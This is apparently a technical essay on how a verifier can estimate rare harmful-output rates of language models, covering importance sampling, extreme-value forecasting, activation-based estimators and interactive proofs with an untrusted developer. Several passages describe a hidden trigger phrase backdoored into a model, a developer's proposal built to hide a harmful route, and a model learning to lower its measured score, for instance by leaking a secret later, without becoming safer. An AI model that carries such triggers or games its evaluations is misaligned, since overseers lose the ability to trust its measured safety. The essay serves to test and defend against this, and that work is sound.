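The same technique provides reliable true values for testing other methods. Yang and colleagues used it to check proposals for events as rare as one in a billion, most of them the appearance of a given word in a short text. Their proposals are copies of the model retrained to favor the event, with a penalty for straying from the original. For 50-token texts and rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 draws from the trained proposal put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while ordinary sampling would have needed 92 million. Even with training included, the method was about 950 times more efficient.

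An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can separate a claim of one in a billion from a challenge of one in a million, but it is far too coarse to tell a rate from its double. The tests also used small models and events that are easy to train toward. When the event required three given words to appear in any order, the saving in samples was at most 196-fold, and 11-fold after training. The proposal has to cover all six possible orders of the words.

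### When the proposal misses a route

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt in two ways. It answers directly in 1 out of 10,000 outputs, and in another 1 out of 10,000 it writes a short story in which a character gives the answer. The true rate of harmful answers is therefore 2 in 10,000. The proposal answers directly in 1 out of 5 outputs but writes the story in only 1 out of 1,000,000.

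The verifier draws 500 outputs. About 100 are direct harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is about 1 in 10,000. The chance that any of the 500 is a story is 0.05%, so the verifier will nearly always report about half the true rate, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate.

The estimate is still unbiased. In one run out of 2,000, a story with a weight of 100 turns up, and the estimate jumps to about 20%, a thousand times the true rate. These rare overestimates bring the average up to the true rate, but a verifier who does one run will almost certainly not see one.

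Statisticians often report an effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), as a warning sign because it falls if a few outputs dominate the estimate, but it doesn't reveal the problem here. The 100 harmful outputs all have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 100, the best possible value. Yang and colleagues note the same limitation in their own method, since the proposal doesn't produce the outputs that would reveal the gap.

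Liu and colleagues built proposals for stories above a high toxicity score, then reused the samples to estimate the rate of stories above a lower score. The true rate was about 2.9 in 10,000. The reused samples from the two proposal-based methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave 1.2 and 1.1 in 10,000, because the proposals had learned to produce only the more extreme stories. Liu and colleagues' own method, which samples only from the real model, gave about 2.9.

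In a dispute, a gap like this may be deliberate. The developer has the weights and the computers, so it would naturally supply the proposal, but it also benefits from a low estimate. It could build a proposal that covers only the direct answers and still hand over only genuine numbers.

Importance sampling is much harder to abuse in the other direction. The weighted average can't be negative and its expected value is at most the true rate, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, however the challenger designed the proposal. The verifier can do better by betting on each output, as in the sequential tests. To test a claim that the rate is at most R₀, each output multiplies the verifier's money by

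1 + λ × (w(x) × h(x)/R₀ − 1),

with λ between 0 and 1. The multiplier averages at most 1 if the claim is true, so the 5% guarantee at $20 still holds. Take the earlier proposal that amplifies every harmful output 2,000 times, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a claim of at most 1 in 20,000. With a well-chosen λ, the money reaches $20 after about 70 draws. The same bet on ordinary samples would take about 156,000.

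A challenger's proposal can therefore refute a low claimed rate with fewer samples, even if nobody trusts the challenger, as long as the challenger fixes the proposal before the draws and the verifier computes the weights. A claimant's proposal can't support a low rate in the same way, because a low estimate may only mean that the proposal misses some of the ways the model can produce the output.

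### Capping the weights

A simple safeguard is to draw some of the outputs from the real model. For each draw, the verifier uses the real model with probability α (here a share of the draws, not an error allowance) and the proposal otherwise. The whole output comes from whichever model the verifier picked. Outputs then follow the mixture

Q_mix(x) = α × P(x) + (1 − α) × Q(x),

and the weight of every output, wherever it came from, is

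w(x) = P(x) / Q_mix(x) ≤ P(x) / (α × P(x)) = 1/α.

With α = 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, a story that turns up has a weight of about 9 instead of 100. The variance is also at most 1/α times that of ordinary sampling, so 500 draws can never be much worse than 50 ordinary ones, even if someone chose the proposal maliciously. The samples that Dorman and colleagues combined form a mixture of this kind. Ordinary stories made up about 3% of the total, which caps the weights at about 35.

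Blending the models token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives a much weaker guarantee. Each token's probability is then at least α times the real one, so an output of T tokens can have a weight of up to (1/α)^T. For 100 tokens, that is about 10^30 with α = 50% and about 38,000 even with α = 90%. The proposal can produce every output the real model can, but possibly too rarely for that to help. Returning to the real model after t tokens lowers the limit to (1/α)^t, which is reasonable if t is very small.

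The cap limits the damage from a missed route but doesn't reveal the route. Of the 500 draws in the example, about 50 are ordinary outputs from the real model, and the chance that one of them is a harmful story is only 0.5%, so the verifier will still report half the true rate almost every time. The ordinary outputs do give the verifier a valid upper limit on the rate of a missed route, but by the 3/p rule, 50 of them rule out only rates above 6%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the verifier needs 30,000 ordinary outputs, the same number as without a proposal.

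It works better to take one proposal from the developer and another from the challenger. The verifier draws a third of the outputs from each proposal and a third from the real model. The weight is again P(x) divided by the average of the probabilities that the three sources give to x. Suppose the challenger suspects the stories and builds a proposal that writes them one time in five. In 600 draws, the verifier then expects about 40 direct answers and 40 stories, which give an estimate of 2 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 10%. A useless or dishonest proposal wastes its third of the draws but can't hide outputs drawn from the other two sources. Each party has a reason to cover the routes that the other would leave out, but the verifier will still miss a route that neither party knows about.

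### What the verifier should ask for

A party that offers an importance-sampling estimate should supply the proposal distribution so that the verifier can draw fresh outputs from it. The estimate should exclude any draws used to choose the proposal's settings.

- **Weights from an unaltered copy.** If the real model serves as its own proposal, every weight should be 1. Small differences between two programs' arithmetic build up over a long text, so both probabilities should come from the same software, with the sampling settings named in the claim.
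- **The average weight of all outputs, harmful or not.** It should be close to 1, because Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) sums to 1 over all outputs. A much lower average means that the draws missed a large part of what the real model writes. It won't reveal a missing route with a rate of 1 in 10,000.
- **The effective sample size of the harmful outputs, and the largest single share of the estimate.** If one output contributes half of the total, the verifier needs more draws or a better proposal. Good values for both don't prove that the proposal covers every route.
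- **Estimates from separately built proposals.** These should agree within their standard errors, and also with ordinary sampling on prompts where the behavior is common enough to count. If they disagree, the higher estimate deserves more attention, since missed routes push estimates down.
- **The proposal's probability for harmful outputs found elsewhere,** such as in user complaints, chat logs or the challenger's own tests. For each one, the verifier computes Q(x)/P(x). If the proposal makes most harmful outputs 2,000 times more likely but makes one of these less likely, it has missed a route, and the verifier has found this out with two passes through a model instead of thousands of samples.

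## Estimate how often rare prompts trigger the behavior

In a dispute about real use, the verifier doesn't know which prompts will arrive. Even if the verifier knew the exact rate for every prompt in a test set, the rates for billions of other prompts would still be unknown, and a few of those prompts may cause most of the harm. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million random prompts has a 99% chance of missing all such prompts, while ten billion real queries would contain about a hundred of them.

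By the 3/p rule, a model that never fails on a million random prompts could still fail on three queries per million, or 30,000 in ten billion. To lower this limit without testing more prompts, the verifier needs either an assumption about the untested prompts or information from inside the model.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A single answer reveals little about how often a prompt triggers the behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore use the rate for each test prompt, which they call its elicitation probability, to forecast the highest rate among many more prompts from the same source.

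The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under its central theorem, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of draws above a level falls exponentially as the level rises. The method has four steps.

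1. Estimate the rate p of each of m test prompts and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high, which is about i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back into a rate. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

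A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the rate by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. That tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The next two bring it to 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

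Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse wrote 100,000 prompts. For each of four models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To get the true rates with less compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence.

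The Gumbel forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, and 72% of them came within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel forecasts.

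The worst prompt isn't usually what the parties disagree about. Closer to most disputes is the chance that n queries, each answered once, produce the behavior at least once:

1 − (1 − q(c₁)) × … × (1 − q(cₙ)).

The chance that at least one of many prompts triggers the behavior can be high even if no single prompt has a high rate. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

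In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured how often they contained a key term. The forecasts of the highest rate were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. But many of these rates were large, and a forecast of a 50% rate can be too high by at most a factor of two.

None of the forecasts covered more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could test that many prompts directly. The line can easily be extended to billions of queries, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

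### Predicting unseen rewordings

Jones and colleagues mostly used a fixed sentence because repeated sampling is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any answer that the grader considers harmful. They put a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries in a test set and tried to predict the worst rate among the rest. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with a rate of at most t, then

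Pr[the highest rate among n new prompts is above t] = 1 − F(t)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of test prompts have a rate above t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does too. The predictions matched the held-out prompts well at several thresholds.

This formula doesn't require the tail to follow a straight line or any other shape, but it can't extrapolate beyond the test set. If no test prompt has a rate above t, F(t) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any number of new prompts. The split also made the task easier because, with 25 rewordings of each query, almost every query must have had some in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that a model's rates on some wordings predict the spread of its rates on other wordings of the same requests, but not that they predict its rates on new subjects.

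### When the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum note that the Gumbel forecast assumes the line stays straight as far as the forecast extends, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that score highest in real use.

The forecast is too low if the scores of rarer prompts rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off near a maximum. Chance also affects the ten highest scores, so the forecast can be far off even if the tail is perfectly straight.

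Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others. With larger samples from the same collection, though, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores they tried, including the length of the reply. Because the errors go in both directions, the verifier can't fix the method by adding a standard safety margin.

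A hidden trigger breaks the second assumption. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, and one real prompt in a million contains it. On all other prompts, the rates are tiny and the scores fall exactly on a line. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. Extrapolating the line might give a highest rate of 1 in 10,000 among ten million queries, even though about ten of those queries would trigger the behavior every time.

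Using more of the test scores or fitting a more flexible curve wouldn't help, because neither adds information about kinds of prompts missing from the test set. Without an assumption about the tail, even knowing every test prompt's exact rate doesn't improve the guarantee. If all m test prompts have rates of practically zero, a trigger could still affect up to 3/m of real prompts, the same limit that yes-or-no results would give.

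Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model until the test set predicts the worst scores in the deployment set. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on new passwords and made the worst leaks far less likely.

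For a verifier, the retrained model is a new version, so a forecast for it doesn't apply to the version people were using when the dispute began. The training also can't correct for a trigger that is missing from the developer's large set. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model can learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They sampled longer replies and found no such leaks, but a verifier should repeat this kind of check with measurements that the developer didn't train on.

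### Estimating from the model's internal activity

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem in a form that allows exact comparisons. Given a model M, a precisely specified distribution D of prompts and a yes-or-no property C of outputs, estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for a prompt x drawn from D,

when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling. They removed the model's own randomness with greedy decoding, so the only uncertainty is in the prompt. The property was that the model's next token is a particular target.

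They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of prompt, such as random strings of English words. For each kind, they ran every model on 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities. They then picked targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method a budget equal to only 65,536 runs.

Two of the paper's methods use importance sampling over prompts instead of outputs. One chooses each token of the prompt separately, favoring tokens that tend to make the target more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have this effect only in combination.

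Both methods can fail if they never find a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's other two methods avoid this by extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The simpler one measures the gap between the target's score and the highest-scoring token's on each prompt, fits a normal curve to those gaps, and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target would score highest. The other method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activity just before the model scores its possible next tokens. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records give 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target.

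The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Suppose each part is extreme in one prompt in 10,000. If they are independent, both are extreme in one prompt in 100 million, but if the same prompts make both parts extreme, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

All four methods beat ordinary sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A verifier in a real dispute couldn't make this adjustment, because the true probability is what the parties disagree about.

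### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models and prompts without that adjustment. Its method, adaptive multilevel splitting, replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. If half of a population passes each of 30 stages, the chance of passing all of them is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. But a few thousand members are enough to estimate the share that passes each stage.

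Here the members of the population are points in the space of the model's internal activity.

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts, record its activity just before it scores the next tokens, and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the records.
2. Draw a population of points from this distribution. Give each point a score, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The target wins when this difference is above zero.
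3. Set a threshold that only part of the population reaches, and record the share that does.
4. Discard the points below the threshold and replace them with copies of the others.
5. Move the copies around at random in small steps that respect the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that would take a point below the threshold. Otherwise the population would contain many duplicates.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

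The product is an unbiased estimate for the fitted distribution, but it may be wrong for the model if the model's real activity has a different tail. Some of the points may also represent activity that no actual text would produce.

### Scoring the estimates

To compare estimates of probabilities that range from one in a billion to one in 100,000, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If T is the true probability and E the estimate, the loss is

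T/E − ln(T/E) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. An estimate ten times too high therefore has a loss of 1.4 however rare the behavior is, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting an honest estimate. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is why Wu and Hilton needed the adjustment.

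Parulekar and Liu's replacement gives a finite loss at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For each target, the loss is

T^(a−2) × ∫ (t − T) × (t + d)^(−a) dt, with t running from T to E.

The small constant d keeps the loss finite at zero, and a sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With a = 1.5 and a tiny d, the loss is about 3.0 whether an estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low. With a = 2, underestimates have a higher loss than overestimates, and setting d to zero gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

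The two importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic logit decomposition never returned zero, but its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more between targets. With a = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With a = 2, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting because that setting penalizes its overestimates only lightly. It also takes much less compute than splitting.

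The choice of scoring rule can therefore decide which estimate looks best, so a verifier should fix the rule before seeing any results. If clearing a dangerous model would be much worse than failing a safe one, the verifier should set a above 1.5. A developer might reasonably object that the best-scoring method tends to give rates that are too high, but the verifier has to accept this to avoid underestimates.

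### Estimating behavior from the weights

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that has since tried to estimate a network's behavior without running any inputs through it. For example, suppose an artificial neuron's input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron outputs positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 sampled inputs would give a standard error of about 0.006.

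In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this to whole networks with a method called cumulant propagation. They describe the activity in each layer by its averages, correlations and some higher-order measures of how far it departs from a normal distribution. They then use the weights to calculate how these numbers change from layer to layer, through to the output.

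They tested the method on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. For networks with two hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller.

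The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Drawing that many samples would be nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, but the method's typical error was still under 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

These networks are very different from a chatbot. The most detailed version of the calculation did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues have guarantees only for random weights, but training gives a model's weights structure that the calculation doesn't account for. There is also no formula that describes the prompts people type.

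In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher who doesn't speak for the whole organization lays out a plan for closing this gap. ARC would watch a model's training, identify structure as it forms, and use that structure to correct the estimates. It would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior on realistic inputs and train the model to lower that probability. But the researcher says ARC has yet to fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates. It has also spent little time on real-world inputs.

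If the plan worked, it could solve the hidden-trigger problem, because the estimate would come from how the model works rather than its behavior on a test set. But ARC wants to watch training, because someone could scramble a finished model so thoroughly that a verifier could learn nothing more from its weights than from its inputs and outputs. So the verifier would need a complete and honest record of the training, which only the developer could supply.

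### Using these estimates in a dispute

Researchers can score these methods only where they know the true rate from brute force, which becomes imprecise for very rare behaviors. Even with 4.3 billion prompts, Wu and Hilton could expect only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion target, so the "true" rate has a standard error of about 48%. Few verifiers could run a large model on billions of prompts and grade the answers. Beyond the range that someone has checked, either party can object that the tail changes shape or that the test set lacks some kind of prompt, and the verifier has no data to test the objection.

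A verifier can at least test the forecasting method on prompts that have already been scored. With 100,000 scored prompts, they can repeatedly pick 1,000 at random, use them to forecast the highest rate among the other 99,000, and count how often the forecast is too low. If the forecasts are often off by a factor of 100, a forecast from 100,000 prompts to ten million deserves no more trust. Even if they are accurate, the method may still fail at ten million, because a trigger that appears in one prompt in five million has a 98% chance of being absent from all 100,000 scored prompts, in which case it can't affect any of these tests.

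A verifier can also check a high forecast more easily than a low one. If a challenger forecasts that one prompt in a million causes failures, the verifier can test more prompts, and any failures it finds will be direct evidence. If a claimant forecasts that failures are a thousand times rarer than the test set could detect, any feasible amount of further testing will probably find nothing, whether the forecast is right or wrong. A low forecast therefore shouldn't be enough to clear a model where the harm would be serious, though a high one can justify drawing more samples.

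Agreement between methods is useful if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose two methods each badly underestimate the rate in one case out of ten. If their failures are independent, both will do so in only one case out of 100, but if the failures have the same cause, both could do so in as many as one in ten. Gumbel forecasts, quadratic logit decomposition and splitting all learn from a sample of ordinary prompts, so a trigger missing from that sample could make all three underestimate the rate. Importance sampling over prompts is a better check because it searches for prompts that cause the behavior, but it can return zero simply because the search failed. Estimates from the weights would be the best check if they worked on large models.

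Before comparing estimates, the verifier should check that they measure the same thing. A forecast that the worst of a million prompts has a rate of 2% doesn't contradict an estimate that the model misbehaves on one query in ten million. If estimates of the same rate disagree, the verifier can look for the kinds of prompt that account for the difference and sample more of them.

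## Get help from one party who knows the distribution but may lie

A developer has usually seen far more of its model's outputs than any verifier could practically draw. The verifier would like to use that knowledge without trusting the developer. Computer scientists call a party in the developer's position a prover, meaning one that knows the distribution, or a good approximation of it, and tries to convince the verifier of a claim about it. An interactive proof is a set of rules for their conversation that provides completeness if the prover is honest and soundness whatever a lying prover says.

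*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) was the first paper to study such proofs for distributions. A prover can help with the earlier pair of sources, where one produces all N outcomes with equal probability and the other uses only half of them. A verifier working alone needs around √N samples to tell them apart. A prover who knows that the source uses only half of the outcomes can name that half in advance. The verifier then draws five samples and accepts if all five fall in it. A source that uses all N outcomes would pass only one time in 32, whichever half the prover named.

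The prover can't help in the same way with the opposite claim, that all N outcomes are equally likely, because there are no particular outcomes it could point to as evidence. Chiesa and Gur proved that checking this claim takes on the order of √N samples, however long the prover's written proof is.

### Checking a description of the whole distribution

Chiesa and Gur also give a protocol that works for any claim. The prover writes down the probability of every outcome. The verifier checks that the claim is true of this description, then uses an identity test, which takes about √N/ε² samples, to check that the description is within ε of the source.

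For some quantities, this greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Without help, estimating a distribution's entropy (how spread out it is) or its support size (the number of outcomes that can occur) takes about N/log N samples. But the verifier has to read a description with N entries. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) showed that about √N samples are enough even if the messages are also only about √N long. For a million outcomes, ignoring constants, that means 1,000 samples instead of about 70,000.

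The verifier sends a batch of samples to the prover, who labels each one with its approximate probability. The verifier then draws a second batch and counts how often its samples match those in the first. If the prover labeled some samples with a probability of 1/1,000, the number of matches to those samples should be consistent with that probability.

A lying prover can pass this count by putting likely and unlikely outcomes under the same tag. Suppose half of the probability is spread evenly over 300 outcomes and the other half over 1,500. Two samples then match with probability 1/1,200 + 1/6,000 = 1/1,000, the same as for 1,000 equally likely outcomes. The true entropy is 10.4 bits, but the false tags imply 10.0. Herman and Rothblum proved that any serious lie that passes the count makes the entropy look too low. The verifier can catch an understated entropy with a further test, in which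 the prover must guess the result of a hidden coin flip.

In this protocol, even an honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation. A follow-up, *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, reduced the prover's work to polynomial time.

### Committing to a description without sending it

These shorter protocols cover only claims that would stay true if someone renamed the outcomes. That includes claims about entropy and support size, but not the rate of harmful answers, which depends on which outcomes are harmful. Herman and Rothblum removed this restriction in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2025). Their protocol covers any property for which a computer, given the full list of probabilities, could approximate the distribution's distance from having that property in polynomial time.

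The prover keeps the list but commits to it, so that the list can't change later. The commitment uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code. The prover arranges the outcomes as the leaves of a tree and labels each leaf with its probability. The leaves join in pairs, the pairs join in pairs, and so on up to a single root. The label at each join contains the sum of the probabilities in the two labels below it and a hash of those labels.

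The prover sends only the root's label, whose sum must be 1. If the verifier asks for the probability of one outcome, the prover reveals the labels on the path from the root to that leaf, along with their neighbors, and the verifier checks every sum and hash. With a million outcomes, the path has 20 steps.

The commitment prevents a lying prover from adapting each answer to the earlier questions or giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. The verifier can then run an identity test by asking about only a few outcomes. A second cryptographic protocol then lets the prover show that the committed list has the claimed property.

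The protocol takes four messages, and the verifier needs about √N/ρ² samples. The verifier must accept distributions within one distance of the property and reject those beyond a larger distance, and ρ is the difference between the two distances. An honest prover needs about N samples, times a factor that depends on ρ. No protocol can let the verifier use many fewer samples, since even checking that a distribution is uniform takes on the order of √N/ρ². The guarantee holds only against provers who can't break the hash function, so computer scientists call this an argument system rather than a proof.

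### Hiding a real sample among random elements

Some lies take much less work to catch. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for an understated support size. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, and the source produces some of them with equal probability and the rest never. The prover claims that the source produces at most 1,000 of them, but it actually produces 100,000.

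1. The verifier draws one sample from the source and picks 30 elements at random from the list of a million.
2. The verifier shuffles all 31 and sends them to the prover.
3. The prover has to point out the real sample.

If the claim is true, the 30 random elements are probably all outcomes that the source never produces, so an honest prover finds the sample 98.5% of the time. If the source can produce 100,000 outcomes, about three of the random elements are possible outcomes too, and the prover can't tell them from the sample and succeeds only 31% of the time. Over three rounds, an honest prover gets every answer right 96% of the time and a liar only 3% of the time. The verifier draws three samples from the source, whereas they would have needed about 80 if they had worked alone and waited for repeats.

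The check works only if the prover doesn't know which element is the sample. Chiesa and Gur showed that if the verifier keeps no secrets and may send only random bits unrelated to the samples, then the length of the conversation times the number of samples must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. With secrets, some claims that would otherwise take √N samples need only a constant number and a very short message. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known protocol without secrets takes about N^(2/3) samples for claims like those about entropy and support size. Nobody knows whether √N samples would be enough.

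A developer that hosts its own model can see every output it sends to the verifier. It could search its logs for the hidden sample, which would make the check worthless. The verifier therefore has to sample from a copy of the model that the developer can't observe.

### Proving that two sources differ

A similar check works on whole texts from a language model. Suppose a challenger says that a service isn't running the reference model. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose between the service and the reference copy, takes one text from the chosen source, and asks the challenger which source it came from. If the two distributions are identical, nobody can be right more than half the time. If they are a distance of ε apart, a challenger who knows both distributions can be right with probability 1/2 + ε/2.

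For the two programs that Price and colleagues compared, that probability is 79%. Thirty rounds would keep both error rates below 5% if winning required at least 20 correct answers, however many texts are possible. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check to show that a verifier can confirm a large difference from a known distribution with a constant number of samples, while confirming that there is no difference takes around √N samples.

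The check is impractical for detecting rare behavior. If the service differs from the reference only in producing a harmful answer one time in a million, the challenger's chance of being right in each round rises from 50% to 50.00005%. Distinguishing the two rates takes about 11 trillion rounds.

### The sliding lie

Biswas and colleagues bring a wider range of claims below √N by letting the verifier make pairwise conditional queries, in which it names two outcomes and receives one of them, with odds in proportion to their probabilities. This is a restricted form of the query defined for sets of any size in *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2012).

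With pairwise queries, the verifier could ask the prover to tag a batch of samples with their probabilities, then check the ratios. If the prover says that one outcome is twice as likely as another, querying that pair should return the likelier one two times out of three. But this check can't detect a prover who multiplies every probability by the same factor. Suppose there are 100 million possible outcomes, and the source picks evenly among 100 of them. The prover claims that it picks evenly among 10,000, and tags each sample with a probability of 1/10,000 instead of 1/100. Each query on a pair of samples returns either one half the time, as it would if the tags were right.

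To catch this lie, the verifier needs the actual probability of at least one outcome. The prover names an outcome y and states its probability. The verifier then compares y with fresh samples to estimate how much of the total probability belongs to outcomes about as likely as y. In the example, all of it does, so a probability of 1/10,000 for y implies 10,000 such outcomes, a number the verifier can test.

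Here the number is too high, so the verifier picks 30,000 elements at random from the 100 million and asks the prover to return one that the source can produce. If there were 10,000 possible outcomes, the list would contain at least one of them 95% of the time, but with only 100 it does so 3% of the time. The prover can't get away with returning an element the source never produces, because the verifier then queries it against a known sample, and that element will never come up.

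Once the verifier has confirmed the probability of y, it can find the probabilities of other samples by comparing them with y. Comparing a very likely outcome with a very unlikely one takes many queries, so the full protocol confirms one outcome at each important level of probability. The table shows the resources the verifier needs for the hardest claims of this kind, omitting constant factors.

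| What the verifier can do | Alone | With a prover |
|---|---|---|
| Draw samples | N/log N | √N |
| Draw samples and compare pairs | At least N^(1/3) | A power of log N |

The messages are still about √N long, but the prover does most of the work of answering them.

Pairwise queries are hard to get from a language model. A verifier with only sample access would have to wait for one of two particular texts to appear. If the verifier has token probabilities, it can compute the probability of each text and doesn't need the query. Prefix access lies between these two. *Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (Meel, Kumar and Pote, 2025) studies a verifier who can fix the values at some positions and sample the others. Its method estimates the distance between two distributions over n positions in about n³/ε⁵ queries, which is 100 billion for n = 100 and ε = 0.1. A language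 model also lets the verifier fix only the first positions.

### Grouping texts to make the numbers manageable

A 100-token text over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has about 10⁵¹⁷ possible values. Protocols that need √N samples would need more than 10²⁵⁸ of them, so none can work on raw text. Herman and Rothblum's argument system can handle a huge set of possible outcomes if only N of them occur, but a language model can produce almost any text.

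The parties can reduce N by sorting outputs into groups. Suppose they agree on 500 topics and 20 kinds of answer, such as a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. A grader then puts each output into one of 10,000 groups, and the developer publishes a table with the share of outputs in each group. The verifier needs on the order of √10,000/0.1² = 10,000 outputs to detect a table that is off by 0.1 in total variation distance. Estimating the whole table to the same accuracy without the developer's help would take on the order of 10,000/0.1² = 1,000,000 outputs.

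If the table passes, its figure for any combination of groups is probably within 10 percentage points of the truth, even if the combination is chosen later. The verifier doesn't need a table to check one combination chosen in advance, such as all refusals, because by Hoeffding's bound about 180 outputs are enough to estimate the overall refusal rate to within 10 points. The table is worth checking if the dispute is about many groups at once, for instance whether the model's answers are as varied as the developer claims.

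Grouping also hides any difference within a group, which can be an advantage because two programs that word the same answers differently will have nearly the same table. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) covers a more general version of this idea, where a test must detect only the differences that a limited class of checks could reveal. An untrusted prover can then convince a verifier that a prediction rule is nearly the best in its class, and the verifier needs no more samples than the test does.

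Grouping doesn't help with rare behavior. A table that leaves out a one-in-a-million group is off by only 0.000001, so it would pass. Detecting an error that small would take on the order of 100/(10⁻⁶)², or 10¹⁴, outputs.

### Why no prover can beat 1/p

If the verifier can only sample the source, provably no protocol can confirm a very low rate with only a few samples.

Suppose the claimant says the rate is p, and the verifier must distinguish this from a rate of 2p. Source A has a rate of p. Source B gives every output that shows the behavior twice the probability that A does, and every other output slightly less, so its rate is 2p. The verifier draws n samples and may question the claimant for as long as they like.

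1. If the source is A and the claimant is honest, completeness requires the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − α.
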